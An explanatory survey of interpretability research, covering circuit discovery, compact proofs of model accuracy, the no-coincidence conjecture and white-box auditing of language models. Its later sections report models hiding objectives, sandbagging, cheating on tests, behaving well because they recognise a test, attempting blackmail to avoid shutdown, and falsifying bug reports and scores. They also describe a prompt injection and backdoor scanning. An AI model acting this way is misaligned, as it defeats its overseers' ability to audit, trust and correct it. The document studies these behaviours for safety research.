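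A popular automated method goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that it can't be solving the hard tasks and probably finds quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why circuits often look right on a test set and then fail on other inputs. The explanation is plausible, but worst-case results can't establish it, because trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues grant this possibility, though they think the experiments so far are evidence against it.

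Hadad and colleagues address the harder problem for limited regions of inputs. They combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the permitted amount. A similar construction covers the patched activations, so the circuit has to work for every value the missing activations could take within a region, not only for zeros or averages. They then remove parts from the circuit as long as the verifier still certifies it. In their experiments, circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing with the network under even very small changes to the input.

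Each removal requires a new proof. If one keeps trying until no single part can be removed, the number of proofs can grow with the square of the number of parts, so 1,000 parts might need on the order of a million proofs. Hadad and colleagues used standard image networks from verification research, which are far smaller than current language models. Their certificates cover only the chosen regions, so the circuit and the network could still disagree on an image outside them.

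### Several circuits for one behaviour

If two different circuits reproduce the same behaviour equally well, the behaviour does not identify the mechanism. Researchers call this non-identifiability. A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows how easily it arises. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has six units:

- v₁ returns x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both return x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both return 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise.
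- v₆ always returns 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of units return 1, and 0 otherwise. Since v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, the output always equals x₂.

The circuit {v₁} does this by itself. So does {v₂, v₄}, because x₂ is determined by x₁ and whether the inputs differ. 16 of the 64 possible selections of units give the right output for all four combinations of inputs, and no amount of input-output testing can distinguish between them.

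In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits against three strict criteria for an ideal circuit: it should do the task as well as the full model, removing it should leave the model unable to do the task, and it should contain no redundant connections. Two of the six were built into a model by hand, and these came close to the ideal. The other four came from trained transformers and fell short to varying degrees. The circuit for continuing a repeated pattern passed two of the three strict tests, and the circuit for completing a computer program's documentation passed the test for redundancy. In two of the four, a fifth of the connections could be removed with little effect.

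These were statistical tests on samples from each task. A circuit passes the first test if the data do not show that it performs differently from the model, which is weaker than a proof that the two perform alike. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still counted evaluation among the field's open problems and proposed a common framework for it.

In the toy network, a perfect score on all three properties would not identify one circuit. Each of the 16 circuits does the task perfectly, and removing any of them leaves a network that always outputs 0. Eight of the 16 leave out v₆, and removing any single unit from one of these eight causes wrong answers. But one of the eight, {v₁, v₂, v₃}, still works if v₂ and v₃ are removed *together*. If we also rule out circuits that still work after several units are removed together, five remain. Choosing the smallest would single out {v₁}, but the other units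 are just as active in the real network.

Trained networks can be ambiguous in the same way. A network with two inputs and two middle layers of two units each can learn to report whether its inputs differ, and it is small enough for a researcher to try every selection of units and connections. Several quite different selections give the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1. Testing them on other numbers can reveal differences but does not settle which one is correct, because one may be more accurate with noise and another when the inputs are multiplied by 10.

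### When one valid explanation is enough

For a safety claim, it may not matter which of several circuits is the real one. A theorem needs only one proof, and a second proof doesn't cast doubt on the first. Suppose x₁ must never affect the toy network's output. Verifying that {v₁} agrees with the full network on all four combinations of inputs proves that it never does, because v₁ ignores x₁. The same result can be proved from {v₂, v₄} with slightly more work.

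This reply is correct if the safety claim concerns the network's outputs and somebody has proved that the circuit agrees with the full network on every input the claim covers. If the agreement is known only from samples, two circuits may predict different outputs for an untested input, in which case at least one prediction is wrong. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or mistaken explanation among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

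A single valid explanation is not enough to show that a mechanism is *absent*. On every run of the toy network, v₄ and v₅ compute whether the inputs differ, but someone who had only the explanation {v₁} might conclude that the network never does this. To rule out such a computation, an inspector has to account for all the units, including those that a circuit for the observed behaviour does not need.

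Removing a capability depends just as much on the choice of explanation. If a developer deletes v₁ to stop the network from revealing x₂, the output is always 0, and the deletion seems to have worked. But v₂ and v₄ still contain enough information to recover x₂, and anyone who later switches off v₃ and v₅ restores the original output.

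## Using a mechanistic explanation to prove a bound on behaviour

Knowing how a network works can shorten a proof about what it does. This barely helped with the six-unit toy network, since anyone could test all four combinations of inputs. But a network with millions of possible inputs may handle most of them in the same way, and someone who understands that mechanism can replace millions of test runs with one argument.

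Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a proof compact if checking it takes little computation. They used transformers small enough to run on every input, so they could compare the bounds they proved with the models' actual performance.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starts, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

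The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the input list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. For lists of 20 numbers, this method would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

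The attention head takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. In the trained models, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list. The head then copies the number with the most weight. In the list 10, 60, 20, 58, the number 60 gets about 12 times as much weight as 58 and 92% of the total, so the model answers 60. The order of the list and a direct connection from the last number to the output that bypasses the head both have little effect.

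A proof can't take this account for granted, but it can use the structure behind it to reduce the number of cases. If we ignore the order of the list, whether the model prefers some wrong answer to 60 depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each position. Compare the list 10, 60, 20, 58 with two simpler ones:

- 10, 60, 10, 58
- 20, 60, 20, 58

The sum for the original list is the average of the sums for these two lists. If the model answers 60 for both, then both sums are negative for every wrong answer. Their average is then negative too, so the model also answers 60 for the original list.

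So the proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose these, however long the list is. The proof assumes the worst order for each list and, with some further reductions in computation, takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every input. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. On 604 other models, the same method guaranteed 94.1% for lists of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, in under two minutes.

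The proof guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy, while a typical model achieves 99.92%. The proof leaves about 790,000 lists of four numbers uncovered, although the model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

Each of these proofs begins with a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The rest of the proof is a record of that calculation for the model's actual weights. If a researcher has misunderstood the model, the calculation gives a low bound, but the bound is still true. The calculation is therefore a sound check, in the sense used in earlier sections, for "the accuracy is at least b".

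### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: trying every input, the proof that considers three numbers at a time, and 100 variants of an even shorter proof that considers only two. To reduce three numbers to two, they group together all numbers well below the largest and assume that the list contains the most harmful of them. They also bound different parts of the calculation separately.

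Separate limits can be wasteful. Suppose a score has two parts that depend on the same number y between 0 and 10. One part equals y and the other equals −y, so the score is always 0. The lowest value of the first part is 0 and the lowest value of the second is −10, so by looking at them separately we can prove only that the score is at least −10. We do better if we first move the average effect of y from the second part to the first, where the two cancel. This trick doubled the accuracy that the shortest proofs could guarantee:

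| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with the cheapest limits on attention and the direct connection | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The accuracy a short proof can guarantee also depends on how closely the model follows the explanation. A 64-by-64 table gives the attention score for every pair of last number and attended number. If the last number made no difference, all rows would be the same and a single list of 64 scores could replace the table. In the trained models, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. In models where it was more dominant, proofs that relied on it tended to guarantee higher accuracy without being longer.

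### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues report that their main obstacle is the part of a model that no explanation covers. The unexplained parts look like noise and do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose 10,000 errors of size 0.01 contribute to a score. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But unless we can rule out that all the errors have the same sign, the proof has to allow for a total of 100.

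This happened even in models with one layer. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table by its strongest pattern leaves only a small error. But approximating each matrix separately, and then assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way, gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too high, so the guaranteed accuracy becomes trivial. Multiplying the matrices out avoids this problem, but the shortcut was meant to save that work.

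Gross and colleagues think compact proofs are hard to find because networks are hard to understand, and that better interpretability research would make them easier to find. The results on attention scores fit this view. But they also suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, someone could understand all the comprehensible structure in a network and still be unable to prove a useful bound.

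### A convincing explanation that proves nothing

Researchers can also use the method to grade explanations they already have. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for mechanistic explanations in general, because a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simpler one allows a shorter proof.

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and a network can learn to report which single rearrangement has the same effect as two performed in sequence. Two research teams had studied networks trained on such tasks and published different explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks and turned one of these explanations into a proof strategy. For every network, the strategy guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%.

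They then found an explanation that combines observations from both teams. The proof based on it starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, a single forward pass establishes the idealised network's accuracy on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network gives the right answer too.

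This proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every pair. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. When Wu and colleagues inspected those, they found that many deviated from the explanation in ways they had not noticed before.

The team behind the explanation that guaranteed 0% had supported it with interventions on the network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still favoured it. A plausible explanation can therefore do well in such experiments and be wrong. But a failed proof doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues concede that the published explanation contains real insights, and that they may have lost more than necessary when they turned it into a proof.

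### From single layers towards language models

The models that Gross and colleagues studied have no layers of ReLU units, which larger transformers alternate with attention layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains such a layer in a transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. Each of the layer's 512 units in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral with a known value. The curve's slope is limited, so the widths of the rectangles limit the error. Yip and colleagues could therefore put a meaningful bound on the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

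In 2026, Hadad and colleagues did the reverse, using a general-purpose verifier to prove that an explanation is correct. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, finding one of the certified circuits described in the previous section took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for a circuit tested only on samples. The certified circuits were slightly larger, with 19 parts instead of 16. Only 46.5% of the circuits tested only on samples agreed with the network throughout the chosen region of inputs, and on another dataset only 9.5% did.

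Hadad and colleagues can sometimes prove that no valid circuit is smaller than the one they found. They look for blocking sets, which are sets of parts from which every valid circuit must include at least one. If {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, every valid circuit contains a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two parts. In some runs, the size of the circuit they found equalled the lower bound given by this kind of argument. The argument requires that adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, which they prove for certain combinations of their guarantees. But the verifier has to analyse the full network as well as the circuit, so here the explanation adds to the work of verification instead of reducing it.

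*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend compact proofs to a language model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which writes simple children's stories. Researchers had to devise the earlier proofs by hand for each task. The new approach starts from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on.

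At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the layer's Lipschitz constant and adds the new error from treating the features as if they did not interact. If every layer has a constant of 3 and adds an error of 0.1, the total after four layers is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 2.7 = 4.

Penalizing the interactions while training the crosscoder can reduce them. The penalty raised the strongest feature's share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder rebuilt the activations almost as well. Even so, the procedure gives a meaningful bound only for a single layer of ReLU units, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes it as "not yet practically applicable to large models". None of these papers proves a useful bound for a complete language model, even one with only 33 million weights.

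### Estimates without a guarantee

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume typical noise instead of the worst case. The result would be a heuristic estimate, which may be much closer to the truth than a proved bound but can also be wrong.

One explanation of the models that find the largest of four numbers is that each model "attends to the largest number and copies it". Most people would find this convincing, but we can't tell from it how often a model makes mistakes. The compact proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. An estimate that treats the unexplained errors as random might come close to the true accuracy of 99.92%, but it would be too high for a model in which those errors reinforced each other.

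Heuristic estimates could be most useful for events too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two features are active together, and each is active on 1 in 10,000 inputs. In a sample of a million inputs, we would see each feature about 100 times but probably never both at once. Assuming the features are independent, we would estimate that they coincide on 1 in 100 million inputs. But if some unusual kind of prompt activates both, they might coincide on 1 in 2 million. The danger would then be 50 times greater than our estimate, and our sample would still miss it more often than not.

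The Alignment Research Center is looking for better methods of this kind. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about its work, methods that use a network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did. The team then turned to the theory of simpler networks with random weights. It conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do so at least as well. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the aim as predictions that are "certifiably at least as accurate" as sampling. Such a certificate would cover the method's accuracy, but a particular estimate could still be off.

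### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this work assumes that a network's behaviour has an explanation in its structure. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this assumption into a mathematical conjecture. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even if nobody could prove it.

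The conjecture is about reversible Boolean circuits, whose gates can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output also ending in n zeros.

A random circuit would have property P only by an extraordinary coincidence. If n is 10, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs randomly, each of these has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability that there are none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has property P for an obvious reason, since it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

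*Computational no-coincidence conjecture: There is a polynomial-time algorithm V that reads a reversible circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.*

The advice serves as the explanation. For the circuit that flips every bit, it could identify the row of NOT gates. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this surprising property has a short explanation that is quick to check. People might not be able to understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center does not require them to, because it wants to use explanations in automated methods, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures.

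V is allowed to make mistakes, so its accepting a circuit doesn't prove that the circuit has property P. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern. Only 2ⁿ different endings matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of becoming n zeros, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of having P. Once we know that the first n bits stay the same, P is no longer surprising. V has to accept every such circuit that has P, and this observation may be the only explanation available, so V will probably also accept many that lack P.

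If V also had to reject every circuit without property P, the advice would amount to a short proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt this equation, which means that whenever a problem's yes-answers have short proofs, its no-answers do too. To see the connection to Circuit-SAT, we can take any circuit D and build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged if D accepts its first n bits, and flips them otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when D accepts no input.

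### Evidence for and against

The case for the conjecture rests mainly on Gowers's principle and on examples from mathematics. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which are unproven. Such examples show that an explanation can come before a proof. But they are weak evidence about all circuits, because people remember the coincidences they managed to explain.

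Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, as its proposers acknowledge. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, the author expects the principle to hold for many systems for uninteresting reasons but to fail in general. The notes also contain attempted refutations, which the author has since marked as not counting. The conjecture's exact wording is also provisional. The Alignment Research Center dropped an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, partly because V could succeed without advice by trying a few random inputs. Someone might still find a similar trick for the current version.

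Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of October 2026, and there are reasons to expect it to stay open. If at most 1% of random reversible circuits have property P, then NP = coNP would imply the conjecture. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that the complexity class P differs from NP. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because one could never rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a particular V that appears to work.

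*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. This makes the choice of 99% less important, but the result is not evidence that any version is true.

For the Alignment Research Center, the surprising property of a trained network is that it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights. The organisation says that if the conjecture is false, it might lose faith that such behaviour can be fully explained and change its research direction. But the conjecture is about one property of reversible circuits, so proving it would not automatically show that trained networks have explanations of this kind. A proof would also show only that suitable advice exists. Someone would still have to find the advice for a given network, and the conjecture sets no limit on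 how long that might take.

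## What inspection has found in trained language models

Nobody has proved a useful bound on the behaviour of a complete language model, so auditors look for particular problems. They can show conclusively that a problem exists. If an inspection suggests that a model has a hidden bias towards some group of users, an auditor can write prompts that bring out the bias, and anyone can repeat the test. An inspection that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because it may have missed a problem. To learn how often that happens, researchers plant problems in models and let others search for them.

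### A game with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment of this kind. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend bottled water or for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to give answers that suit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the model.

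Marks and colleagues tested whether teams with black-box or white-box access could discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

The game shows that auditors can find a hidden objective when one is present. It shows little about how much inspecting the weights helped, because four teams are too few to separate the effects of different methods, and some of the methods that Marks and colleagues used do not require access to the model's internals. By Amodei's account, the teams had to find out *what* was wrong with the model, whereas a real auditor does not know whether anything is wrong.

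In a later game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately do badly on capability tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models, so a black-box audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is not hiding abilities.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues turned the game into a reusable benchmark. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from invented documents that describe it, and half from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. The researchers then gave every model either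 a weaker or a stronger form of training not to admit to its behaviour.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a language model. It questions the audited model at length and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counts as a success if any guess is right. Using only ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

Three black-box tools let the auditor go beyond ordinary chat by writing the beginning of the model's reply, having the model write the user's next message, or having it continue a text outside any conversation. These tools made almost no difference when the auditor had to write the texts itself. When another language model supplied many varied texts, success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

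The auditor could also use one of five white-box tools:

- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active in a layer.
- The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next piece of text.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Two kinds of steering add a fixed direction to the activations, for example one that separates honest from dishonest answers.

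How much these tools helped, compared with ordinary chat, depended on how the model had been trained:

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change in success rate with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Transcripts | weaker | less than 1 point |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | stronger | −3.8 points |

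The tools' results differed widely, which the averages do not show. Activation oracles beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the auditor then followed these false leads.

In one group of models, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. The auditor identified it in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It identified the behaviour in 15 when it used either of two black-box tools with varied texts. For the models that flatter Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. Having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the model, because the invented users claimed to work at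 Anthropic.

Those invented users resemble the users in the model's training data. Having the model continue raw text also worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates of up to 86.6%. A model's outputs can thus reveal its training data, which can be more useful to an auditor than seeing its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues adopted document training from the auditing game, so the game's model may have been unusually easy to audit for the same reason.

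Sometimes a white-box tool provided the right evidence and the auditor failed to use it. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results and nothing else. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the formats used in programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have drawn the right conclusion.

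A successful audit in the benchmark shows that a problem is present, but an audit that finds nothing can be weak evidence that there is none. On the hardest models, which had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training, the auditor succeeded in only 22.2% of audits, averaged across all tools. If we initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and an audit with that success rate finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 44%. This holds even if the auditor never reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. With a success rate of 86.6%, the chance would fall to about 12%.

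Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than problems that develop gradually during ordinary training.

### Reading words from activations

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's activations make it more likely to produce, now or later, even if the model never produces them. Suppose raising an activation in a middle layer by a tiny amount raises the score of the word "fake" by 1, 2 and 3 times that amount in three texts. The average effect is 2, so an activation of 5 adds 10 to the lens's score for "fake". The actual lens adds up the effects of all activations in a layer. It averages over 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific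 to a single text.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from the auditing game at the point just before it replied to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words in the middle layers, although the questions had nothing to do with reward or bias. Neither word ever appeared for a similar model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word for the model with the objective. This is good evidence of a difference between the two models, but the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice these two among words such as "chat" and "assistant".

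They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming prompts, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while it showed almost none for a comparison model. On prompts unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of a problem, so an auditor who tried only everyday conversation would have missed it.

The suspicious words appeared when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet practised it in reinforcement learning. They may therefore partly reflect those documents, and an auditor can't tell from such words alone that a model will cheat.

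### When a clean test result depends on knowing about the test

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to examine why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had passed a safety test. In the test, the model plays an assistant with access to a company's emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model passes if it does not blackmail him.

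Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had already classified the situation as invented. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "fictional" and "simulation", from the activations. After this, the model called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%.

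From the first 180 runs alone, we could be 95% confident that the model attempts blackmail in fewer than about 1.7% of runs on these prompts. That bound still holds, but the intervention shows that the model refrained from blackmail in those runs partly because it treated the scenario as a test. White-box access thus weakened the case that there was no problem, which black-box testing had seemed to support.

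Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this was only one reason for the good behaviour, because the altered model still refused in most runs and often argued that blackmail is wrong. The 7% figure applies to the altered model, so it is not an estimate of how often the original model would attempt blackmail in a real company.

### What the lens leaves out

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the words the lens can read account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. Much of the rest is routine processing. For example, language models track how many characters a line contains because this helps predict where the line will end. The count does not appear in the lens unless the task requires the model to use it explicitly.

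The lens also works poorly for ideas that no single word expresses, and it does not show how the words it lists are related. From "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can guess that the model is working out how many legs a spider has, but other lists make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would reveal all misaligned reasoning, and they suggest that it might miss a sufficiently practised behaviour. A list without suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

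Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the *External commentary*, he expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He expects many false positives and does not expect the lens to reliably flag everything important, which he thinks basically no existing interpretability technique would do.

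### White-box methods before release

Anthropic now uses methods of this kind to test new models and describes the tests in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs. Attribution graphs trace how features contribute to one another and to the output on a particular input.

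Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to several cases from the same round of testing. In one, Opus 4.6 was supposed to find a bug in a large program. It failed, inserted a bug itself, and prepared to report it as one it had found. The word "fake" appeared in the lens when the model wrote that it would "add" something, before its text mentioned deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers.

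The transcripts alone show that the model invented a bug and falsified scores. The lens adds some evidence that these were not innocent mistakes, which matters for deciding what to correct in training.

A readout can also make a model's behaviour look less suspicious. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing program gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's answer did not mention the claim, which could look like an attempt to hide bad news about its developer. But the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model processed the results. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had recognised them as a prompt injection, a text planted to manipulate it. This does not explain why the answer also included research progress that the model had made up.

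In April 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reported on a more capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the card, lists some of the features Anthropic examined, with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features most influenced the model's behaviour. The labels only summarise what each feature seems to respond to.

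Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions become more informative as the rebuilt activations get closer to the originals.

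But a description can contain false details and still allow a good reconstruction. For example, it might mention "a nurse asking about doses" when the activation encodes only the topic of doses. If the second model ignores the nurse, the false detail doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that free-text descriptions are more likely than their word lists to include things that are not in the activations.

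### Looking for planted triggers

A model with a backdoor may behave normally on every input that an auditor is likely to try. In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme to detect backdoors in finished models, for people who use models trained by others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that two main strategies emerged.

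The first strategy, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the inspector has a set of reference models to compare against. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect statistically. The second strategy, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially on larger models.

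The two strategies provide different kinds of evidence. An anomaly in the weights is only a reason for suspicion, because networks with different weights can compute the same function, as networks A and B from an earlier section do. If trigger inversion finds an input that causes misbehaviour, anyone can run the model on it and see the result.

Even then, the trigger may have arisen without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own when they learn misleading shortcuts. For instance, a model trained on photographs of cows in meadows may associate cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a weakness just like a planted one, so both kinds are worth finding.

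The value of a negative result depends on how often the scanner misses backdoors and how common backdoors are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models on a website have backdoors, and that a scanner detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of the clean models. It would flag 9 models with backdoors and about 500 without. About 9,500 models would pass, including one with a backdoor, so passing the scan would reduce a model's risk of having a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This assumes that the scanner was tested on backdoors like those on the website.

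That last condition is often hard to meet. Reese and colleagues report that a technique developed for images often fails for text, and that adapting one to a new domain took the teams considerable work. They call large language models an unsolved challenge, because the number of possible texts makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible. Even when a scan succeeds, no known method is certain to remove the backdoor without harming the model's normal performance. For some backdoors, the cryptographic results from an earlier section rule out any guarantee that efficient inspection will detect them.

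### A brain scan for AI

In April 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability could become something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of revealing many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He compares testing a model's behaviour to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. He thinks such testing is not enough because a deceptive model may behave well when people are looking.

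He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would bet strongly that it would become a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive sooner.

Meeting this goal would not provide a guarantee, since a test that detects most problems will still miss some. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features.

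A clear MRI scan is reassuring because doctors have scanned many patients whose illness they later confirmed by other means, so they know roughly how often the scan misses something. For language models, the closest substitute is a collection of models with planted problems, such as the 56 in the benchmark, but nobody knows how closely the planted problems resemble ones that arise on their own.

Nanda (2025) replied a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He does not expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to that level of reliability, and he acknowledges that Amodei's essay does not make so strong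 a claim.

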